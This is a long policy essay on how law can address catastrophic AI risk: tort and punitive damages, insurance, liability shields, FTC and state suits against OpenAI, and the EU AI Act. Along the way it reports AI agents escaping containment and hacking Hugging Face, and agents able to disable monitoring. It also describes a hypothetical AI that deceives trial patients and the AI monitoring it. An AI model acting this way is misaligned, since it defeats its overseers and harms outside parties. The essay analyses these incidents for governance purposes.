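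The table assumes that the developer pays whenever the disaster happens, as it would under strict liability. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing, so better containment would save it the whole $50 million, which is still too little to make the containment worth buying. Under strict liability, the containment becomes worth buying once the developer is worth $400 billion. OpenAI's investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025, but a company whose model had just caused a disaster would not keep that value for long, and the worst scenarios would cost far more than $500 billion.

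### Collecting early through smaller cases

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks courts could make AI companies pay for catastrophic risks before a disaster happens. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to charge the company for the risk it imposed on everyone else.

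In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. It also deceives the AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred patients would receive a further $20 million.

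The same method would solve the problem in the worked example. The developer's expected liability falls $450 million a year short of the expected harm. If the developer has a 1-in-10 chance each year of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, a court would have to award $4.5 billion in punitive damages each time, which a $50 billion company can pay. Better containment would then save the developer $225 million a year in expected punitive damages, because it would halve the shortfall, and another $25 million in ordinary liability. The total saving of $250 million exceeds the $200 million cost of containment, so the developer would pay for it.

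The scheme depends on there being smaller accidents. If one happened only every 200 years on average, the award would have to be $90 billion, more than the company is worth. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the method fails where "warning shots are unlikely". An AI system that concealed its aims until it could do enormous damage would give no such warning. The scheme also gives companies a reason to prevent the embarrassing small accident and ignore the large one. In a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this danger and replies that damages should depend heavily on whether the same precautions would reduce both risks.

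Existing law is a serious obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a risk that never materialised. The Supreme Court has also limited them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's method charges the company almost entirely for endangering such people. Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to make the change. A statute would give companies fair warning but would not remove the constitutional question.

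Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk rests on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury will know more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. That advantage is limited because, according to Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the jury should use the estimate a reasonable developer would have made when training or releasing the system. The accident can help experts choose which dangers to examine, but it should not raise the estimated probabilities.

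### Whether a chatbot suicide could be the smaller case

Dozens of families are already suing AI companies, so it is tempting to let their cases carry the extra damages. Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share that can test this idea:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the company can expect to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the precautions halve both risks, EP is 1. If they halve the risk of injury but cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the company's compensable harms.

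EP is close to zero for a chatbot suicide, because crisis hotlines and age checks would not keep an AI agent inside its test environment. It would be close to 1 for the Hugging Face break-in, because better containment and a quicker response to alarms protect against both small and large accidents. A break-in like Scenario B is therefore the natural case for Weil's damages, if the victim can sue over its losses.

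The formula falls short of the idea behind it because it compares a case only with the company's other cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that suicides make up 90 percent of a developer's compensable harm and have an elasticity of 0.02, while break-ins make up the rest and have an elasticity of 1. The average elasticity is then 0.118. The families of those who died by suicide would collect about 15 percent of N, or $69 million a year in the worked example, for a danger that has almost nothing to do with their loss. If the company expected no break-ins, they would collect all of N. A legislature that adopted the formula would need to add a minimum elasticity.

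The two kinds of harm overlap somewhat. A company that reviews alarming conversations can notice both a suicidal teenager and a would-be poisoner, so a suicide that followed ignored alerts might be some evidence about the risk of Scenario A, though it would have little bearing on loss of control.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry faced the same problem of damage that no company could pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and caps their liability for an accident. If the damage exceeds the operator's insurance, the other operators must contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the accident itself.

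Trout (2024) proposes adapting this system to frontier AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to buy insurance. Nobody else would be liable. Because bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, a cap well above its wealth, backed by insurance, would make more money available than there is now.

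Insurance can also make companies safer. An insurer that stands to lose billions has a reason to inspect its customers, advise them and lobby for stricter rules. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect plants, and the operators' own mutual insurer requires its members to join an industry body that also inspects them. That body once helped get a utility's chief executive removed by telling the utility's board and the regulator about warnings that management had ignored. AI developers rarely face anyone with that much leverage.

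Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, but in the worked example it would. With a $200 billion cap, developer and insurer together face an expected cost of $200 million a year. Better containment saves them $100 million of that, so they would not spend $200 million on it until the cap reached $400 billion. Weil objects to a cap on more basic grounds, arguing that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. If so, developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves, and a cap passes part of it to the public.

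Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers have sometimes cut prices to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. Insurers do the most good for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, since a company that injures its own customers already loses business. For AI, Trout recommends a legal requirement to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, though the article also says that insurers would not achieve these benefits without a mandate.

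Two further proposals deal with losses too large for private insurers. One, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier developers jointly pay any damages that one of them could not, with riskier firms paying more. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) would instead have the government insure these losses and charge each developer a fee for every large training run. In the worked example, a fee that covered the $450 million shortfall would fall by $225 million if the developer halved the risk, so it would give the same incentive as Weil's damages before any small accident happened.

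Setting the fee is difficult. Nuclear operators paid for government cover according to their plants' power output, so running a plant more carefully did not lower their fees. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay the most to those whose answers were more common than other respondents had predicted. In theory this rewards honesty. Honest experts can still be wrong about an event that has never happened, but so can the expert witnesses on whom Weil's juries would rely. The survey would at least produce one estimate for the whole industry instead of a different one in each courtroom.

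These proposals show that the sceptics are mostly right about lawsuits under current law but wrong about the obstacle. Scenario C would produce thousands of injured plaintiffs, but the threat of their lawsuits would still be too weak because the developer could not pay them. Weil's method would fix this through a lawsuit by someone who had suffered a modest injury, and Trout's fee would need no plaintiff. Both would almost certainly require legislation first.

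### Shields against liability

Some proposals would weaken the threat of lawsuits in return for safety measures. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met the standards could not be sued over harm caused by people who misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

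Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Ball also notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. The telephone analogy is good for ordinary fraud but weaker for Scenario A, because an AI, unlike a telephone, could correct a weapon maker's laboratory technique.

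The shield would not cover Scenarios B and C. More than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Ball wrote that few people would dispute OpenAI's liability if a model escaped from its test environment and started defrauding strangers. For misuse that kills thousands, the exchange could even be good. In the worked example, the threat of liability is worth only $25 million to the developer, and a competent annual audit might well prevent more harm than that. The exchange is worse for accidents the company could afford to pay for, because the threat of a lawsuit works there.

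Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that would have made developers liable to non-users whenever a human who did what the AI did would be liable. Courts would have presumed that the AI had the necessary state of mind. That would suit Scenario B well. California's SB 813, in its form at the time, would have shielded developers that met standards set by third parties.

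The most generous liability shield appeared in Illinois in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected a developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that an AI system committed on its own. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan and a report on each model, and follow the plan before release, without any check by an auditor.

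The bill would have removed the threat of lawsuits in cases where that threat still deters developers. A $50 billion company can pay for a $2 billion accident, so it has a strong reason to prevent one. The threshold was also absurd, since a careless developer would have been liable for 99 deaths but not for 100.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444 and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior, the law professor who wrote about *Tarasoff*, told Munis that the law does not usually require intent or recklessness for highly dangerous activities. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists only extensions of a committee deadline after February, the last to April 24.

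In May, OpenAI told the Illinois senate that it did not support the liability shield and had only been silent about it. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes that testimony and a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. The governor signed SB 315 (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026), so Illinois got yearly audits without having to protect developers from lawsuits.

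## Regulators who can act without a victim

A private plaintiff normally has to show an injury, but a public authority enforcing a general law often does not. The sceptics' five premises omit this route. By December 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), at least ten states and the European Commission were suing or investigating OpenAI, partly over AI agents that had escaped its control. The FTC and the European Commission were also investigating Anthropic.

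### The FTC's test for unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Nobody has to lose money, so a car maker that advertises a crash test rating it never earned breaks the law even if none of its cars crashes.

Unfairness does not depend on what the company told anyone. Since 1994, the Act has required the FTC to show three things:

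1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Selling an electric heater that is prone to catching fire meets this test. A fire does serious harm, buyers can't see the bad wiring, and a slightly lower price doesn't justify the risk. The FTC could act before the first fire, because the injury only has to be likely.

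The main difficulty for catastrophic risk is how likely an injury must be before the FTC can act. In 2016 the FTC found that a medical laboratory, LabMD, had acted unfairly by leaving a file on about 9,300 patients exposed on a file-sharing network, although nobody could show that a thief had used it. The FTC reasoned that a small chance of a large injury can be enough, much as the court in *Ethyl Corp.* had read the Clean Air Act. A federal appeals court suspended the order later that year, doubting that the statute's word "likely" could cover a low probability. In 2018 it threw the order out as too vague, without settling what "likely" means. If the court's doubts were right, creating a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of a disaster would not be an unfair practice, however many people the disaster would kill.

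The Act protects consumers, but the residents of a city under biological attack may not be customers of the AI company. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) suggests that this may not matter. Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques without properly checking that they owned the bank account, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. An appeals court held Neovi responsible as well as the fraudsters, even though the account holders had never dealt with the company. The FTC could use the case against a company whose model helps a criminal. But Neovi's users had already stolen from many people, while Scenario A has no victims because the would-be bioweapon maker has not yet attacked.

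The FTC can order a company to stop a practice, and it can ask a federal judge for an injunction against a company that is breaking the Act or about to. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but most companies settle and accept an order that typically lasts 20 years, and each breach of that order can bring a fine of more than $50,000. A settlement could commit OpenAI to containment rules and outside audits, but it would bind only OpenAI. The FTC can't license models, and its procedure for writing industry-wide rules on unfair practices usually takes years.

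### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by September 30, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not been public before, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later it sent them civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) describes each demand as more than 50 pages long, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and says Axios also reported that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify about their products. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

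Such a demand makes a company hand over evidence. It does not order the company to change anything or mean that the company broke the law. But it lets the FTC ask for the logs without waiting for a developer to report an escape or a victim to complain.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is considering a deception case, which would compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. Such a case would avoid the argument over likelihood, but, like California's penalty for breaking a safety plan, it gives companies a reason to promise less. That incentive is somewhat weaker because hiding a known danger can also be deceptive.

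### Eight suits in one day

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on October 14, 2026. The eight states share the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits rely mainly on state consumer protection laws, many of which resemble the FTC Act, and Montana also makes claims under its privacy law. Florida had sued in June on similar grounds. Its ten counts also include negligence and product liability (*Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*).

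The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. They give examples of the chatbot assisting with suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions, and they also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Most of these harms have identifiable victims, but a state may not have to rely on them. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, for instance, generally lets the attorney general get an injunction over a false claim without proving that anyone believed it or lost money.

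Catastrophic risk is a secondary part of these suits. The states cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Idaho's complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms to the public. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. SB 53, California's frontier law, contains no restriction this severe.

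A judge will probably not grant that request in a consumer fraud case. An injunction normally has to fit the violation, and OpenAI could cure a false claim about safety by correcting it. Iowa's count on testing fits the danger better, but it may not meet the state's definition of an unfair practice, which requires that the practice "causes" substantial injury and lacks the federal words "likely to cause". If the count depends on that definition, Iowa would have to show that the tests had already injured consumers, but the obvious victim is a technology company in another state.

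In August, a coalition of states led by Iowa's attorney general had first sent OpenAI a letter telling it to stop the tests behind the hack until it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way", according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. OpenAI had no legal duty to comply.

### California sues over the escape itself

The closest real case to Scenario B, in which an undirected AI system breaks into other firms' computers, reached a California court on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both of which long predate AI. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property, and in a public nuisance case they usually must show a distinct injury.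 The attorney general does not have to show either.

Investigators can ask companies about incidents that have not been made public. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own finding that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

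The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Penalties for deception could be far larger, because a court may count every misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading materials it had circulated about its pelvic mesh implants.

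Court orders could matter more than the money. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI end the nuisance, which could mean tighter containment or a pause in some tests. The state will have to persuade the judge that the danger already interferes with the public's rights, though so far only a few companies have lost some data and paid for repairs. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. Knowledge was important in California's case against lead paint makers, where an appeals court in 2017 held companies liable for promoting paint they knew was dangerous to children.

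### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with these dangers directly. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Most duties apply even if the model has never hurt anyone.

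The Act defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole that can spread on a large scale. The definition does not name loss of control, though the preamble mentions unintended problems of control. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must assess loss of control and three other specific risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that EU law covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law.

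The code also avoids the gap that let OpenAI stay silent under SB 53. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, within five days, even if no one is injured. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, so a report would have been due by about July 25. In Scenario A, however, the company would probably not have to report until someone was hurt, although it would already have to assess and reduce the risk.

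Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and make a provider reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for negligent as well as intentional violations. Stanciuc's *EU ‘currently assessing’ OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers to its questions and could open formal investigations that month.

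### The exemption for research and testing

The companies have a serious defence. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the break-ins, and that some point to its research exemption. This exemption covers research, testing or development on a model before the provider puts it on the market.

The exemption fits the unreleased research model in OpenAI's hacking test well. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model tested, was already on sale, so the exemption should not protect it if OpenAI had released it in Europe. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which this was not. The Commission could still argue that the exclusion applied once the agents reached the internet, but a better argument is that the Act requires providers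 to deal with systemic risks arising from a model's development, not only from its sale.

The Commission therefore has a good case over the released model and a weak one over the unreleased model. That is a significant gap in a law on loss of control, because developers usually run their most capable models internally before selling them. The duties began in August 2025, but the power to fine began three weeks after the attack, so the Commission may also have to concentrate on failures that continued after August 2.

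| | FTC | State attorneys general | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A: help with a bioweapon, no attack | Possible if a small chance of mass death counts as "likely", or if the company misled customers about its safeguards | Much the same, with public nuisance as an extra argument in some states | Covered if the model is on the European market, through the duty to assess and reduce the risk |
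| Scenario B: undirected break-in, no injuries | Possible, most easily as deception | California is already suing | Covered for a released model, disputed for one still in testing |
| Strongest remedy | An order against one company, with penalties for breaking it | A court order and penalties against one company | Withdrawal of the model and a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover |

In Scenario A, the American agencies would also have to suspect something before asking for records, whereas the EU requires the company itself to look for the danger.

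### Whether general words reach too far

Critics of consumer protection suits over escaped AI object that the words "unfair" and "nuisance" don't tell a developer how to contain an agent. The hotel company Wyndham similarly argued that the FTC had never told it which security measures the law required, after hackers broke into its computers three times and stole the card details of more than 600,000 guests. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2015 because Wyndham could see that the FTC Act weighs the likely injury against the cost of preventing it, and the second attack should have removed any doubt. OpenAI is in a similar position because it knew of earlier escapes, but a company surprised by its first escape would have a much stronger objection.

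Courts have also stopped some attempts to stretch old laws. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a legal product. Enforcement also depends on who holds office. A new attorney general could drop California's suit, and a new majority at the FTC could lose interest in AI.

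Defenders of general wording reply that it lets the law reach what nobody foresaw. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, legislators chose not to list the unfair practices they had in mind, explaining in their report that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field." AI escapes are a good example of why they were right. California's legislators wrote a statute on evasion of control in 2025, but its definition of a reportable incident did not cover the first big case. The state sued instead under a much older law against unfair business practices.

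General laws work best as a backup to narrower ones. They can cover an accident that the drafters of a narrower law did not foresee, but they give developers little guidance beforehand. The EU combines a broad duty with a detailed code that can change without new legislation, which gives companies more warning and keeps some of the flexibility of a general law. American agencies have to develop such standards one settlement or judgment at a time. The FTC began investigating LabMD in 2010, and the courts did not finish with the case until 2018.

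## Whether a law needs victims to pass

Courts and attorneys general can apply old laws to new dangers, but only a legislature can set up a licensing system or give officials the power to halt a test. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws against catastrophic AI risk before any catastrophe happened. The sceptics' fourth premise, that legislators won't act because there is no political force to pass a law without victims, is therefore false if taken literally. A milder version is more plausible. Victims may make a law so much easier to pass that legislators leave harms without victims until last.

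That version conflates a psychological claim, that one named victim moves people more than a statistic does, with a political one, that victims and their families organise and pressure legislators. Most of the evidence for the psychological claim has not held up, but the political claim is better supported.

### One hungry child and several million

The best-known evidence on how people respond to identifiable victims comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters described food shortages affecting millions of Africans. Others showed a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83,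 compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics.

Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave Rokia only $1.36, and the lesson did not help the millions, who got $1.26. In a later experiment with 159 people, Rokia's story raised $2.38 alone but $1.43 when combined with the statistics. If politics worked the same way, a campaigner at a hearing would win more support with one bereaved mother's story alone than with her story and statistics together.

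Small and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to catastrophic risk. People gave more to a house-building charity when they heard that a needy family "has been selected" for the house than when they heard that one "will be selected". Nobody learned who the family was in either case. The victims of a future epidemic are undetermined, like the family yet to be selected.

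These results have held up poorly. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 of them and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how people responded. The effect was reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as when a request for money came with a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame. One of the largest experiments in the pool, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

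Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, then reanalysed the same pool. They found signs that journals had published successes and left out failures. After they corrected for this, the correlation fell to 0.002, and the data were about 15 times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. They also repeated the Rokia experiments, registering their plan in advance, and found no effect. The replication isn't perfect, because their participants gave away imaginary money, whereas Small and colleagues had handed out real dollars. But another team repeated a related experiment from 2005, about sick children who needed an expensive drug, with 1,835 Americans instead of the original 120 participants, and also found no effect on donations.

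Support for a policy is a better proxy for lawmaking than a donation is. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference in donations, volunteering or support for policies. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), identified victims evoked stronger feelings, but those feelings did not reliably lead to larger donations. A legislator may therefore be moved by a victim's story at a hearing without changing their vote.

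Nobody ran these experiments on legislators, and I would not expect five dollars on a campus to tell us much about a committee vote.

The sceptic's argument does not depend much on the psychology, though, because a bill needs sponsors, witnesses and votes, and people can supply all of these even if they do not respond unusually to photographs.

### Families in the room

On September 10, 2026, Maria Raine held up a photograph of her son Adam at an event in Sausalito for California's new child safety laws. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows her between two members of the State Assembly. One of them, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

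Families like the Raines can affect legislators in a way statistics can't, because they keep coming back. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a repeat offender killed her 13-year-old daughter. Four years later Congress pressed the states to raise the drinking age to 21. People had been dying in drunk-driving crashes for decades, but now their relatives had an organisation that could testify, call reporters and keep track of how each member of Congress had voted.

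The families in the chatbot cases have plausibly had a similar effect. Of the state AI bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), only 3.8 percent concerned chatbots and 2.9 percent concerned frontier or foundation models. The number of chatbot bills then rose sharply. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 in 34 states by August, and they note that high-profile incidents often drive such bills. By November the Future of Privacy Forum's updated tracker listed nearly 126 bills in 37 states.

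Frontier bills stayed rare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports "only a handful" each session. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* lists about a dozen under what appears to be its label for frontier models, though some of them may have little to do with catastrophe.

| | Chatbot laws | Frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Share of state AI bills tracked in 2025 | 3.8 percent | 2.9 percent |
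| States that enacted one in 2025 | Five | Two |
| Bills in 2026 | 98 by August, nearly 126 by November | Between a handful and about a dozen |
| Enacted in 2026 | At least a dozen | One, or two with Connecticut |
| Rough pass rate in 2026 | One in ten | Too few bills to say |

Connecticut is a borderline case. Engine says the state's SB 5, which also has rules on chatbots, regulates frontier developers, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) counts only California, New York and Illinois.

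Victims seem to affect how many legislators take up a subject more than the odds that any particular bill passes. Governors had signed 11 of the 98 chatbot bills by August, or about 11 percent. LawAI's figures for all state AI bills in 2025 give a rate of about 12 percent, or almost 150 laws from more than 1,200 bills, so a chatbot bill was no more likely to become law than the average AI bill. Frontier safety may even have done better, with one or two laws from somewhere between five and a dozen bills. That count is so small that one more or one fewer law would change the rate greatly.

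The difference has other explanations besides victims. Far more people use chatbots than read frontier developers' safety plans, and campaigns over children and social media had already built the coalitions. In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Julia Powles, who directs a technology policy institute at UCLA, said policymakers feel they "missed a trick" with social media and don't want to repeat the mistake.

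Chatbot bills also have broader political support than frontier bills. Democrats introduced 53 percent of chatbot bills and Republicans 46 percent, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and conservative states such as Idaho and Nebraska have enacted them. Legislators also introduced frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), but every state that has enacted one has a Democratic governor. A teenager's death may help a bill most where voters distrust regulation.

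### Why the totals do not measure protection

The number of laws passed is a poor measure of their effect, since a dozen weak laws can do less than one strong one. Maine's 2025 chatbot law only requires businesses to tell consumers when they are talking to an AI, while Tennessee's 2026 law, by Engine's account, makes it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support. A count can also include laws that are not yet in force. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had companion chatbot laws on September 1, but only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The other nine start in 2027.

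Frontier laws differ less from one another, because New York and Illinois largely copied California. CSIS notes that the strictest proposals for regulating frontier models failed and more moderate ones passed. The lack of victims could explain this, since a sponsor with no bereaved families to call on may have to settle for whatever the companies will tolerate.

The record on chatbot laws gives some support, but not much, to the idea that a law needs victims to pass. In 2025 California's governor vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, a strict bill on children's access to chatbots, even though families had already sued over several deaths. He signed the milder SB 243 instead. A year later the legislature returned with SB 1119, which includes risk assessments and audits. By contrast, after the 2024 veto of the frontier AI bill SB 1047, the next bill was weaker. Illinois fits the idea poorly, since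 it added yearly audits to its frontier law without any victims to prompt them.

### Who pushed for the frontier laws

Researchers, advocacy groups and some people inside the industry pushed for the catastrophic-risk bills, as families did for the chatbot bills. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, backed SB 1047. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the governor to approve it. Encode, Nathan Calvin's advocacy group, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

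Their opponents had more money. The New Republic reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against SB 1047. OpenAI later subpoenaed Calvin for every document he had about SB 53 and its possible effect on the company.

The lack of victims did come up as an argument against SB 1047. In a letter asking for a veto, eight members of Congress complained that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable" ones such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes. The New Republic answers that California already had laws against deepfakes and employment discrimination. The legislature still passed the bill two weeks later. The letter may have helped lead to the veto, but the governor said in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

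In Illinois the decisive change was OpenAI's sudden support for the bill. MultiState says this support helped, and credits advocates with pushing for the audits, which they had failed to get into the two earlier laws. OpenAI hoped that matching laws in a few large states would set a national standard. That is a good reason for a company to back a law, but relying on its support, which a movement of victims would not need, gives the company considerable influence over what the law contains.

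### The break-ins as a focusing event

Illinois legislators passed their bill in May 2026, and the governor signed it two weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-ins therefore influenced none of the three frontier laws. Whether they influence the next one depends on whether they worked as a focusing event.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses that term for an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The harm also has to fall mainly on a particular place or group of people. An event can meet this definition without killing anyone. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which killed nobody, federal regulators rewrote their rules on training and emergencies, and the industry set up the body that still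 inspects its plants.

The Hugging Face break-in fits most of the definition. It was sudden, it suggested that something worse could happen, and almost everyone outside the two companies heard about it in the same week. It fits less well when it comes to the people affected. More than 100,000 people left their homes around Three Mile Island, and they knew which reactor they were afraid of, but an escaped AI system doesn't threaten one local community in particular.

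It did get officials' attention. California held a hearing in August, the governor issued an order in September, and several attorneys general went to court. Yet in the same weeks the legislature enacted SB 1119 and did not change the definition in SB 53. The comparison is a little unfair, since SB 1119 had already passed one chamber by August, while OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 only ten days before the session ended.

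Congress had bills it could have taken up, and some were older than the break-ins. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published on September 15, describes several:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish safety plans, and would override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control.
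- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

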